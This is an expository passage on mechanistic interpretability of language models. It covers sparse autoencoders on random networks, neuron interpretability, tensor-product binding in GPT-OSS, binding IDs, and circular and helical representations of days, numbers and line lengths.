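If a dictionary describes what a model has learned, the method should work much worse on a model that has learned nothing. In 2025, Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this by applying sparse autoencoders to transformers with random weights. The autoencoders found features there too, and these scored about as interpretable as features from trained models under an automated labelling procedure.

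A random network still receives real text and turns different words into different vectors, so an autoencoder can learn a feature for the word "Paris". The description "the word Paris" will then predict very well when that feature is active. Heap and colleagues suggest that the text itself may already contain many sparse, overlapping concepts, which a random network largely preserves. Alternatively, the random network may create superposition of its own.

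Some features of trained models clearly come from computations the models have learned, and *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) does not claim that all of them are artefacts. But an average interpretability score can be high without many such learned features, so the score does not show whether a dictionary has captured them. The flexible maps in the previous section had the same problem, since they matched an untrained network to a procedure it could not perform. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites the 2025 paper on the question of whether sparse autoencoders beat random baselines at all.

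### A second look at neurons

All of this work assumes that single neurons are too muddled to serve as units. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire who had helped establish that view, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that it was largely mistaken. Cammarata re-examined the neuron for cats and cars and found that it responds to V-shapes. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes have the opposite effect on it.

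Cammarata distinguishes two reasons why one neuron might respond to different things. One is superposition, in which the network groups concepts that happen not to interfere, so we learn almost nothing from the grouping. The other is what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron extends from one concept to related ones as it learns. For example, one language-model neuron began by detecting "iy", then extended to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result might call the neuron polysemantic, although each step makes sense.

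Some of his evidence from image models is experimental. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 had seemed interpretable. When he retrained the network with a more modern architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, he judged 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer easily interpretable. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage of neurons caused superposition, neurons in smaller versions should combine unrelated things. He reports that they instead represented broader concepts. For example, a smaller version might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger versions had several neurons for more specific kinds.

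For language models, his estimates come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. A neuron can fire positively or negatively, and he treats each direction, or pole, separately. About 90 per cent of poles had one main job, another 7 per cent had two related ones, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. He warns that the figures depend on how much weight one gives to weak firing and on what counts as one job.

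*I Can See Everything*, a long commentary on the essay, points out that the 90 per cent is not directly comparable with the 1.7 per cent of neurons that his project at OpenAI could interpret in 2023, because the older figure came from GPT-2-XL, a much older model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata has since re-examined 500 randomly chosen neurons from the same model and found one main meaning in about 70 per cent. A difference between models can't explain that increase, but it is still unclear how much of it comes from better tools and how much from a more generous standard.

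Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the standard is too generous. Several of the neurons in the essay still look polysemantic to him. Inspecting examples rarely settles the question, because an ingenious person can find something in common between almost any two inputs. Sometimes, though, an unlikely connection is real. Cammarata describes a neuron that responded to "pr", base64 strings and some Bengali text. When he decoded the strings and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words in both.

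A better test is whether a short description predicts what a neuron does on new text and what happens when researchers interfere with the neuron. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study that Cammarata co-wrote, tried this with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron firings during each run increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent, so its predictions seem to depend mostly on the strong firings, which are the easiest to describe. Using descriptions that AI agents had written, another model could tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy, though this comparison is easy because a random passage will usually be about something else.

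In a more demanding test, Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron and replaced its firing with values simulated from the description. In the range where neurons fire strongly, the simulated values repaired 73 per cent of the damage that such a replacement could repair. The researchers also found that most neurons have a single role, or one that matters far more than the others, but they accept that some are polysemantic. These results come from the company promoting the idea, and other groups will need to repeat them.

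Neurons have one clear advantage as candidates for a model's own units. They are part of the network, so two researchers who study the same model will find the same neurons, whatever seeds they use. The model's designers fix the number of neurons before training, while an outside researcher chooses the size of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. Still, the car neurons suggest that neurons, like dictionary features, become finer when there are more of them.

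Activations would still contain superposition even if every neuron represented a single feature. In GPT-2-XL, 6,400 neurons in each layer add their vectors to an activation of 1,600 numbers. At most 1,600 directions can be at right angles in that space, so some of these vectors must overlap. We could see what the network adds to an activation at each step, but anyone who has only the final activation would still have to separate the sum into its parts.

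### The same space, divided differently

The seed experiments alone make the case against a fixed dictionary look stronger than it is, because two dictionaries can contain different units and still describe the same thing. In the coloured shapes example, the six-feature and nine-feature dictionaries share no features, but both can express the same scenes because "blue square" in one is "blue" plus "square" in the other.

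One-to-one matching can miss a feature that the other dictionary represents as a combination of several features. Suppose the Einstein direction were an equal mixture of three directions at right angles to each other. Its cosine with each would be 1/√3, or about 0.58, so it would count as unmatched by Paulo and Belrose's standard, even in a dictionary that contained all three. Some of their unmatched features may be mixtures like this, in which case 42 per cent understates how much the two dictionaries have in common.

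However, showing that two whole dictionaries span the same space would prove very little. Pythia 160M has 768 numbers per activation, so 32,768 directions will normally span all 768 dimensions even if they are random. A good reconstruction is also weak evidence about individual features. In Munigety's experiment on GPT-2 small, the full autoencoder accounted for 99.7 per cent of the variation in the activations, but the fifteen features that responded to particular names accounted for only 31 per cent.

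The claim is informative when it is about small groups of related features. Leask and colleagues swapped such groups between dictionaries of different sizes, and reconstruction improved on average. This suggests that the dictionaries cover many of the same regions of meaning but divide them in different places, as languages do with the colour spectrum. The features that recur across seeds, such as the one for adverbs of frequency, are the best candidates for stable words. For most other features, there is currently stronger evidence that a region recurs than that a unit does. Even a recurring region may reflect the structure of the text more than anything the model has learned.

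## Whether the units combine by rules

The meaning of a sentence depends on the order of its words as well as on which words it contains. Suppose a sparse autoencoder found perfect units for three words, with the vectors [2, 0] for "cats", [1, 1] for "chase" and [0, 3] for "dogs". If an activation is just the sum of its units, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" both produce [3, 4], and no later layer can recover who is chasing whom.

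A system has to encode which elements are present and which position each one occupies. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. It arises in arithmetic and logic as well as in sentences, since 4 − 7 differs from 7 − 4, and "if P, then Q" differs from "if Q, then P".

A model could give the two sentences different sums by having a separate unit for every combination, such as "cats as subject" and "cats as object". But with 300 nouns and 12 positions, it would need 3,600 units and would have to learn each one separately. It would also be the kind of system Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised, in which the units for John as the one who loves and John as the one loved have nothing in common. A system with rules could use just 300 vectors for nouns, 12 for positions, and one way of combining them.

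### Multiplying fillers by roles

In 1990, Smolensky proposed the tensor product representation, a way to combine vectors into structures. He called the elements of a structure fillers and their positions roles, and gave each filler and each role a vector. To bind a filler to a role, we multiply every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector. If "cats" is [2, 1] and the subject role is [1, 3], the result is a table with the rows [2, 6] and [1, 3]. This table is the tensor product of the two vectors, written f⊗r. The sum of the tables for all the filler-role pairs represents the whole structure.

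McCoy and colleagues use a slightly more general version:

W(Σ f⊗r) + b

Here W is a set of fixed weights that turns the summed table into a vector of the length the network uses, and b is a constant vector. W also covers networks that store the same structure in a rotated or stretched form.

Suppose A is 1 and C is 3, and the roles are [1, 0] for the first position and [0, 1] for the second. Then CA is 3 × [1, 0] + 1 × [0, 1] = [3, 1], and AC is [1, 3]. Adding the letters without their roles gives 4 for both.

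We can read these vectors at a glance only because the roles are so simple. With the roles [1, 1] and [1, −1] instead, CA becomes [4, 2] and AC becomes [4, −2]. Neither 3 nor 1 appears in [4, 2], but we can still recover both letters. The dot product with [1, 1] is 6, and half of that is 3, so C comes first. The dot product with [1, −1] is 2, and half of that is 1, so A comes second. This procedure, called unbinding, is exact as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. A network's activations could therefore follow a strict grammar that nobody would notice by looking at the numbers.

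### Are the parts really there?

Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that this kind of structure does not explain systematic thought. A classical machine that writes "A and B" on its tape also writes "A", and can respond to that "A", whereas a network that produces [4, 2] does not also produce a 3 or a 1. They argued that the letters and roles occur only in our description of the vector, so they cannot cause anything in the network.

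Smolensky accepted that the constituents are not parts in the classical sense but held that they still explain what the network does. Our example shows how this is possible. Flipping the sign of the second number turns [4, 2] into [4, −2], which is the vector for AC. The same step swaps the letters of any other pair, since a pair x, y always has the vector [x + y, x − y]. The step never extracts a letter, but the only simple way to describe it is in terms of letters and positions.

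Defenders of the language of thought are not satisfied with this. *How LLMs Might Think* discusses the view that a mind can have distributed, structured representations without computing over them, and doubts that such representations would be of any use. The dispute is partly about what "constituent" means and partly empirical. If the constituents matter, replacing one with another inside a real network's activation should change the network's behaviour in the way the description predicts.

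### Replacing a network's activations with a formula

Smolensky's proposal described how one could build a network with such representations. In August 2026, McCoy and colleagues, including Smolensky, asked whether ordinary networks learn them in training. Their method, DISCOVER, starts with a hypothesis about the fillers and roles in each input. It then searches for the filler vectors, role vectors, W and b that make the formula's output match the network's activations as closely as possible. Finally, the researchers replace the activations with the formula's output and run the rest of the network. If the network still gives the right answers, the formula has captured the information that the rest of the network uses to produce them.

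Their simplest case is a small recurrent network that reverses lists of letters. One half of the network turns the list into a single vector, and the other half writes out the reversed list from that vector alone. The fillers are obviously the letters, but there are several plausible sets of roles. For the list Q M Z C, the researchers' five role schemes give:

| Role scheme | Q | M | Z | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
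| Left to right | first | second | third | fourth |
| Right to left | fourth from last | third from last | second from last | last |
| Bidirectional | 0 before, 3 after | 1 before, 2 after | 2 before, 1 after | 3 before, 0 after |
| Neighbours | start and M | Q and Z | M and C | Z and end |
| Bag of words | present | present | present | present |

The researchers trained ten copies of the network, all of which reversed new lists perfectly. With bidirectional roles, the formula could replace the first half of the network with at least 99.98 per cent accuracy in every copy. Right-to-left roles did nearly as well, but left-to-right roles did poorly, which makes sense because a network that reverses lists has to start from the end. The bag of words, which is plain addition, also failed.

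These failures are important because we learn nothing from a method that always succeeds, and Sutter and colleagues showed that a sufficiently flexible map can match a network to any procedure. The formula is much less flexible. With left-to-right roles, for example, replacing a Q at the start of a list with a V must change the vector by exactly the same amount in every list. Extra parameters do not guarantee success, because the neighbour scheme has 729 roles and did worse than the bidirectional scheme with 21.

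Bidirectional roles also worked for three other network designs and for two other tasks, copying a list and interleaving letters from its two ends. Average accuracy was at least 97.3 per cent in every combination. When the task was to sort the letters alphabetically, their original order was irrelevant and the bag of words became a reasonably good description, which suggests that networks encode order mainly when the task requires it.

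### What a full stop encodes

Language models are harder to study in this way because they produce an activation for every token at every layer. McCoy and colleagues began with the activations at the full stop ending a sentence, because it is the first token that can reflect the whole sentence. They studied five layers in each of seven language models, from GPT-2-XL to Gemma 3 27B.

They first checked that the activation at the full stop encodes the sentence, by training a separate decoder to reconstruct the text from that activation alone. The decoder was always right for simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet". Its accuracy was usually above 85 per cent for lists of three to five nouns and above 50 per cent for more complex sentences. A reconstruction with a single wrong word counted as a failure.

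The formula could replace the activations of the simple sentences perfectly with only three roles (subject, verb and object). But the subject is always the second word in these sentences, so this result doesn't show whether the roles depend on grammar or word order. The complex sentences, such as "The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer", vary in structure, so they can be used to test this. For them, roles based on word order did substantially better than roles based on each word's place in the grammatical structure, even when the researchers trained the decoder to output a grammatical analysis instead of the sentence. The full stop's activation is therefore more like a copy of the sentence than a grammatical analysis of it.

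In the middle layer of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, the decoder reconstructed 71 per cent of the complex sentences from the real activations but 96 per cent from the formula's imitations, although it was trained only on the real ones. McCoy and colleagues think that the real activations realise a symbolic structure imperfectly and that the formula produces a clean version of it. They take this to support what Smolensky calls limitivism, the view that networks approximate symbol systems without exactly being them. The result suggests that the decoder relies on something like the formula's structure. But the formula builds each vector from the words of the sentence, so it cannot leave out a word, as the model can. Some of the 25-point gap may therefore come from information missing from the real activations.

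### Editing one part of a sentence

The full stop experiments used a new decoder to read the representations, so they do not show whether the language model itself uses the structure. McCoy and colleagues therefore tested GPT-OSS itself on six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and rewriting sentences in the passive, in the present tense or as questions. They replaced the activations for the input at all 25 layers, except those for wording that was the same in every example, and then had GPT-OSS produce the answer.

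In the best description, each activation encoded its own token and all the earlier ones, with roles specific to the task. In "The spy helped the poet", for example, the activation for "helped" encodes "The", "spy" and "helped", and the role of "spy" is roughly "subject noun, relative to the verb". Under this description, GPT-OSS did almost as well with the formula's activations as with its own. The largest gap, 2.36 per cent, was in arithmetic.

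The researchers then edited single constituents. In our letter example, CA is [4, 2]. To change it to CB, where B is 2, we subtract A in the second position, [1, −1], and add B in that position, [2, −2]. The result is [5, 1], which unbinds to 3 and 2. Replacing one letter has changed both numbers in the vector.

In GPT-OSS, such edits could change a filler. Given "−2 + 3 * −4", replacing the 3 with an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type worked 97.8 per cent of the time. Edits could also change a role. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the researchers subtracted "polite" as a modifier of the object and added it as a modifier of the subject. GPT-OSS then behaved as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Moving an adjective worked in 98.0 per cent of cases, a relative clause in 95.8 per cent and a prepositional phrase in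 89.2 per cent. The average success rate over 31 kinds of edit was 90.3 per cent.

This is the strongest evidence so far that a language model's activations have something like grammar, because the edits changed the model's own computation and had specific effects. It also bears on Fodor and McLaughlin's objection, because exchanging one constituent usually has the same effect as exchanging a symbol would, even though the constituents may not sit side by side in the vector.

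When the researchers edited only the activation of the word in question, however, changes of role worked much less often, though changes of filler still worked nearly as well. A word's identity seems to be stored mostly in its own activation, while its place in the sentence also depends on the activations of other tokens. Unlike the full stops, these activations reflected more than word order. In a further test with two of the rewriting tasks, edits succeeded when they respected the structure of the sentence but mostly failed when they respected only word order.

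McCoy and colleagues take the shortfall from 100 per cent as another sign that the symbols are only approximate. Errors in the estimated filler and role vectors could also explain it, since they would lower the score even if the network's own symbols were exact.

### Combinations the formula has not seen

None of this rules out a separate unit for every combination. The formula could learn one vector for "cats as subject" and an unrelated one for "cats as object", and edits would still work. To test this, McCoy and colleagues withheld some combinations while fitting the formula. For example, the fitting data might include C in several positions but never in third place, and other letters in third place. The formula should be able to predict the vector for C in third place if the network binds letters to positions in a regular way, but not if each combination has its own unrelated unit.

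The researchers compared the results with a generous baseline. Take the list A M C D Q W, and suppose the formula has never seen A, C or D in these positions. It can place M, Q and W, which leaves three letters for three gaps. There are 3! = 6 ways to fill the gaps, so guessing succeeds one time in six. With n unseen combinations of letter and position, guessing succeeds 1/n! of the time. If only one combination is unseen, one letter and one gap remain, so the baseline is 100 per cent. Only lists with two or more unseen combinations can therefore show whether the formula does better than guessing.

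For nearly all the networks, the formula did far better than the baseline on larger numbers of unseen combinations. This held for the full stops in all seven language models and for GPT-OSS on every task except arithmetic. The exception among the letter networks was one design that interleaved lists. When the researchers ran the test on artificial models whose encoding they knew, the formula generalised if the binding was regular and failed otherwise. So the roles and fillers in most of these networks seem to be reusable, a property called role-filler independence that the language of thought requires.

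The experiments don't show that the network uses exactly the roles the experimenters chose, because a scheme can succeed while containing more than the network does. For example, bidirectional roles would also fit a network that only counts from the left. The experiments also don't single out the tensor product, because several other ways of binding vectors are special cases of the same formula. The inputs came from templates, and a short conventional program could solve all the tasks. Ordinary prose, where a phrase may be partly idiomatic and partly literal, might not fit such a scheme as well. The formula describes the form of the activations, not how the network produces them. McCoy and colleagues do not claim that GPT-OSS computes tensor products, and they leave open how later layers process the result.

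### How a model keeps track of who lives where

In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied how models bind things together while reading. They used short passages that might place Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. To say which city Bob lives in, the model has to connect Bob with Thailand, not France, and it can learn this connection only from the passage.

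They found that the model adds matching tags, which they call binding IDs, to the two members of a pair. The activation for "Alice" is approximately a vector for Alice plus a vector for tag 0, and the activation for "France" is approximately a vector for France plus a matching vector for tag 0. Bob and Thailand get tag 1. When asked about Bob, the model selects the country whose tag matches his.

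To test this, they estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging over 500 samples, then used it to swap the countries' tags. Before the swap, LLaMA 30B, a language model from 2023, answered at least 99 per cent of the questions correctly. After the swap, it gave the original answer at most 3 per cent of the time, because it now placed Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Swapping the people's tags as well restored at least 97 per cent of the correct answers. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

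The tags are also reusable. With three people and three countries, tags from the same task gave 88 per cent accuracy, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Tags from a task about coloured shapes gave 71 per cent, but tags from a task with longer biographical descriptions gave only 47. A tag therefore seems to mean something like "these two belong together", whatever the two things are.

Addition works here, though it fails for "cats chase dogs", because each activation contains only one item and one tag. If the model added Alice, Bob, tag 0 and tag 1 together in a single activation, the sum would be the same whichever tag belonged to Alice, and the binding problem would return. A model can bind by addition as long as it keeps each pair on a separate token, but it needs something like multiplication to pack several pairs into one activation, as GPT-OSS appears to do.

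If researchers can detect which tokens belong together, they can try to read whole statements from activations. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt proposed doing this in 2024 with what they called propositional probes. Such a probe aims to recover the statement that Bob lives in Thailand, which is much closer to a translation than "Bob" and "Thailand" separately.

Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model used a mechanism other than binding IDs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on ten binding tasks. They found that models retrieve items by their place in the sequence of pairs, but that this is reliable only near the beginning and end of the context. Models compensate with a lexical mechanism, which finds an item through the word it is bound to, and a reflexive mechanism, which uses a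 pointer to the item itself. Feng and Steinhardt's results are consistent with this, since they used two or three pairs at a time and found that a model confuses tags that lie close together.

Binding also does not imply that a model keeps a complete record of the situation. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B on descriptions of seven boxes whose contents change, with up to three objects in each box. The researchers trained a probe for each of 100 possible objects but found no consistent record of all the boxes in the activation for the final token. A failed probe is only weak evidence that information is absent, but the model may well work out a box's contents from the earlier text when it needs them.

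### Representations that respond to rules

These studies all examine how models store structure, but a language of thought also needs processes that respond to that structure. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) looked for such processes in Llama 3 70B. The tasks required the model to work out an abstract rule from examples. For instance, given "lamp pen lamp, cup tree cup, shoe door", it should continue with "shoe", because each group has the form ABA.

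They describe three steps, each carried out by attention heads, which are separate units within a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads replace the words with variables, so that "lamp" and "cup" both become A. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads continue the pattern over the variables and predict another A. In later layers, retrieval heads look up the word that A stands for in the current group, in this case "shoe".

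If this account is right, the middle step depends on the form of the sequence and not on its words, which is what Fodor and Pylyshyn said networks of this kind lacked. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) found the first step again in the researchers' own model. When they patched the outputs of individual heads between sequences that followed different rules, three heads in the first layer had the effect expected of heads that carry the variable. But both studies concern one narrow type of puzzle, and a mechanism for copying patterns is far from a general ability to reason by rules.

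### The case for association

*How LLMs Might Think*, published in April 2026, argues that if language models think at all, they probably think only by association, as when someone hears "Paris" and thinks of France because the two ideas are linked. On the account of inference mentioned earlier, this is not reasoning, because reasoning means following a rule, such as the one for inferring "G" from "F" and "if F, then G", which works for any F and G.

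Models could fail this standard either by having no structured representations or by having ones that play no part in their later processing. For the first possibility, the paper cites the philosopher Colin Klein, who argues that models represent structure without using structured representations, much as the phrase "a three-storey house" describes a building with three floors without having three floors itself.

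The GPT-OSS experiments count against the first possibility, because a single label for a whole sentence would not let researchers move "polite" from one noun to another or predict the vectors for combinations they had left out. The experiments count less clearly against the second, because the edits show that the output depends on the constituents, but not that the steps in between follow general rules. Yang and colleagues' three steps are more relevant to that question.

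The paper's main argument is about behaviour. People can break an association only by extinction, such as ringing the bell without the food until the dog stops salivating, or by counterconditioning, which attaches an opposite value to the stimulus, whereas they can change an inference by giving reasons. According to the paper, further training on text changes a model by extinction, and training on human ratings does so by counterconditioning. Adjusting a setting such as the randomness of the output does not count as another way to break an association, because it does not act on any particular transition.

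That leaves conversation, where models do seem to respond to reasons. The paper grants that learning from examples in a prompt does not look much like association. But it argues that a reason can move someone only if they believe it, that a model's beliefs are in its weights, and that conversation does not change the weights. This seems to be the weakest step in the argument. The paper counts passing judgements as thoughts, along with lasting beliefs, and a passing judgement could be in the activations. When Feng and Steinhardt swapped the tags, the model changed its answer about where Bob lives even though its weights stayed the same. The model used information from the passage to answer, whether or not we call that information a belief.

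### Systematic behaviour and systematic representation

A model's behaviour can be less orderly than its activations suggest. *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) compared the two in four families of models. It tested whether the models recognise that a red car is a red vehicle but a small elephant is not a small animal, and that a trenchcoat is a coat but a turncoat is not. It asked the models about such cases, and used linear probes and similarities between activations to check whether the activations reflected the same distinctions.

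The relevant information was detectable above chance throughout, often most clearly in the middle layers, but the models' answers were much more erratic. On a task about whether adding an adjective preserves the truth of a sentence, LLaMA 2 7B scored 78 out of 100 before it was trained to follow instructions and 18 afterward. Larger models often did worse than smaller ones.

The contrast may be smaller than it looks. On the task with the elephants, five of the twelve models scored exactly 33.33. A model gets that score if it gives the same answer to every question and both answers are equally common, so some models may have given one answer regardless of the prompt. The probes may also have detected something simpler than composition. A probe could learn that "alleged" usually changes the truth of a sentence without detecting how the model combines it with "thief". Dhar and colleagues acknowledge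 that they did not test whether the models use the information the probes detected.

Good behaviour is equally poor evidence of systematic representation, including in the experiments on logical rules mentioned earlier. GPT-OSS solved 76 per cent of its syllogisms, but even that does not settle whether its activations contain logical operators. The formula describes how the words of the premises are encoded, but does not show whether "no" works as a negation in every inference.

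McCoy and colleagues also discuss why networks with regular representations still often fail on new combinations. In a 2020 study, networks that had encountered "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it appeared as an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may impose regular structure only on the combinations a network actually meets. They illustrate this with word2vec, an older program that learns one vector per word. Its vector for "king", minus "man" plus "woman", was close to its vector for "queen". But the program looks up each word's vector in a table, and if "queen" had never occurred in its training text, the table would not have contained the right vector for it. Similarly, a network could have a regular place for "hedgehog as object" in its space of activations and still not produce the right activation when it reads the sentence. The GPT-OSS experiments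 do not test this, because the researchers withheld combinations from the formula and not from the model.

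## Information held as shapes and quantities rather than symbols

Numbers and days of the week have a natural order, unlike words such as "dogs" and "poets", and the days repeat in a cycle. In the best-documented cases, language models store such a value as a position on a curve, so that neighbouring values, such as 41 and 42 or Sunday and Monday, have similar activations. This seems more like the position of a clock hand than like a word. A model could instead give every number and day an unrelated symbol and learn their order separately.

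### The days of the week

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that need more than one direction to represent. Each entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary is a single direction, so the dictionary tends to represent a circle with many similar entries. The researchers grouped similar entries and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, one group showed the days of the week in order around a circle, and other groups showed the same pattern for the months and for the years of the 20th century.

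A point on a circle has two coordinates, but they are not independent features, because knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other. Engels and colleagues treat a group of dimensions as a single feature if no rotation can separate it into parts that vary independently or never occur together.

Calendar sums can be done by turning around the circle. Each day is a step of 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees, so "three days later" is a turn of 3 × 360/7, or about 154 degrees. If Monday is at 0 degrees, Friday is at 4 × 360/7, or about 206. Turning another 154 degrees from Friday gives 360, which is Monday again, so the method needs no special rule for the end of the week.

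To find out whether models use the circle, the researchers gave them 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and 144 similar ones about months. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the day questions and 125 of the month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10 correctly, although it has circles too, so a model can represent days and months in a circle without being able to do the arithmetic.

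To test causation, the researchers moved the activation for the day in the question to another day's position on the circle and set everything else in the activation to its average over all the questions. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as patching in the whole activation for the other day. Later layers therefore use the position on the circle to identify the day, but the test does not show how they add days to it.

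### Adding on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the activation for a number a is approximately

h ≈ C · [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), …, cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

where C is a table of fixed weights. The first entry grows steadily with the number. The others place it on four circles, which it goes round once every 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, so the researchers call the whole shape a generalised helix.

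On this account, the model adds two numbers by adding their angles on each circle. For 27 + 64, this gives:

| Steps per turn | 27 | 64 | Sum of angles | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 144° | 288° | 432°, the same as 72° | 1 more than a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 252° | 144° | 396°, the same as 36° | last digit is 1 |
| 100 | 97.2° | 230.4° | 327.6° | 91 |

The last circle alone could give the answer, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart, so the smaller circles help to distinguish them. This method needs no separate carry, which is consistent with Sutter and colleagues' finding that Llama 3.1 8B did not rely on the "carry" they had located.

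Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by changing GPT-J's activations while it worked on a sum. They replaced the activation for the first number with one the helix formula produced for a different number, then measured how much the score of the new correct answer rose. At the best layer, it rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they used the different number's real activation. A general-purpose summary of the activation with the same number of dimensions raised it by 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so flexibility alone doesn't explain the formula's success.

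However, the helix does not fully describe how models represent numbers. It did worse than the general-purpose summary on multiplication by 1.5 (5.16 against 6.65), and it also fell short on integer division and simple equations. Kantamneni and Tegmark also could not isolate the step that combines the helices for two numbers into the helix for their sum.

### Six months after August

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) examined that step in Llama 3.1 8B and found that the model does calendar sums by adding numbers rather than by turning the calendar circle. To find the month six months after August, it first adds 6 and 8 on number circles like those in the table, then converts 14 to February.

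The evidence comes from patching activations between sums and questions about months. When the layer 18 activation from "6 + 8 =" was patched into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Patching from a question about months into a sum made the model output the expected total in over 60 per cent of cases, including those where it added a stray 100 and gave 114 instead of 14. The total was often right even when the model had named the wrong month, so the error must have come later. A circle for the answer month only became reliably detectable at the final token in layers 22 to 25, after the model had done the addition.

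The model's addition depends mostly on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of that layer's neurons. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the others in the layer reduced it only to 86 per cent.

The turn of 154 degrees therefore describes the geometry correctly, but this model does not add days that way. Other models may work differently. The calendar circle may instead come from patterns in the training text, where how often two months appear together depends on the interval between them. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) proves that this regularity produces a circle in simple models of word meaning. A shape in the activations can thus reflect how people write about a subject without showing what the model computes with that shape.

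### Counting characters in a line

Researchers have traced a curved representation through most of the computation a model uses to track line length. Emails and computer code often have a maximum line width, so a model that predicts such text must work out when a line is full, even though its input tokens don't show how many characters they contain. Barez and colleagues recount that researchers had already found single neurons tracking line length in recurrent networks in the mid-2010s.

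Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku represents character counts. They averaged its activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lay along a twisting curve. Six dimensions captured 95 per cent of the variation. A linear probe could still predict the count, accounting for 98.5 per cent of its variance, so the probe's success does not show that the model stores the count along a single direction.

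The curve bends through six dimensions, which keeps the 150 counts clearly separated without requiring very long vectors. Placing the counts along a straight line with the same separation would require some very long vectors, and giving each count its own direction at right angles to the rest would take 150 dimensions.

The model stores the line width on a second curve and has to compare it with the character count on the first. One attention head does this by rotating the curves relative to each other, so that each count lines up with a slightly greater width. The cosine similarity between matching points is at most about 0.25 before the rotation and close to 1 afterwards. The head therefore responds strongly when the line is almost full. Other heads use different offsets, and together the heads estimate how many characters remain. The model then compares this estimate with the length of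 the next word.

In one test, the line limit was 50 characters, the current line had 42, and the next word, "aluminum", would not fit. The model correctly predicted a line break. The researchers could change this prediction by replacing the average activation for 42 characters with the average for other counts, altering only the six dimensions of the curve. Erasing these dimensions had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. This is strong evidence that the model uses the curve to predict line breaks.

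### Seven points or a ring

If the weekday circle is continuous, like a clock face, the points between Monday and Tuesday should also mean something. Engels and colleagues found some support for this, because the activation for "very late on Monday" lay slightly towards Tuesday. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) also reports that distances along curves in the activations match differences in the model's output.

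Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, came to a different conclusion about the weekdays. They moved the activations of Llama 3.1 8B around the circle in equal steps. The model's behaviour changed smoothly when they did this close to the output, but at layer 2 it barely changed near each day and then changed rapidly between days.

They also tested whether the gaps between days encoded anything. Clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, about as much as irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. A move of the same size in a direction off the circle changed the predicted hour by one to two hours, so the model does encode the time of day, but off the circle. The gaps did not represent doubt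 between two days either, since doubt moved the activation towards the centre of the circle.

On this evidence, the weekdays are seven symbols arranged in a circle, which makes them more like words than the circle suggests. Part of the jumpiness comes from the names of the days being separate tokens in the output, though Gupta and colleagues still found a weaker pattern after excluding those tokens. They also point out that weekdays are discrete to begin with, so colours, for example, might give a different result. Character counts look more like an analogue quantity. Probes for the count were typically off by about five characters, as we would expect if the model holds an approximate length rather than one of 150 distinct symbols.

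### A list or a formula

When a model stores a quantity on a curve, a list of active features describes it poorly. Gurnee and colleagues found ten dictionary features for the number of characters in a line. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, so a line of 50 characters activates both. A word-for-word translation would list two overlapping ranges, and the reader would have to compare how strongly each feature was active to work out that the count is 50.

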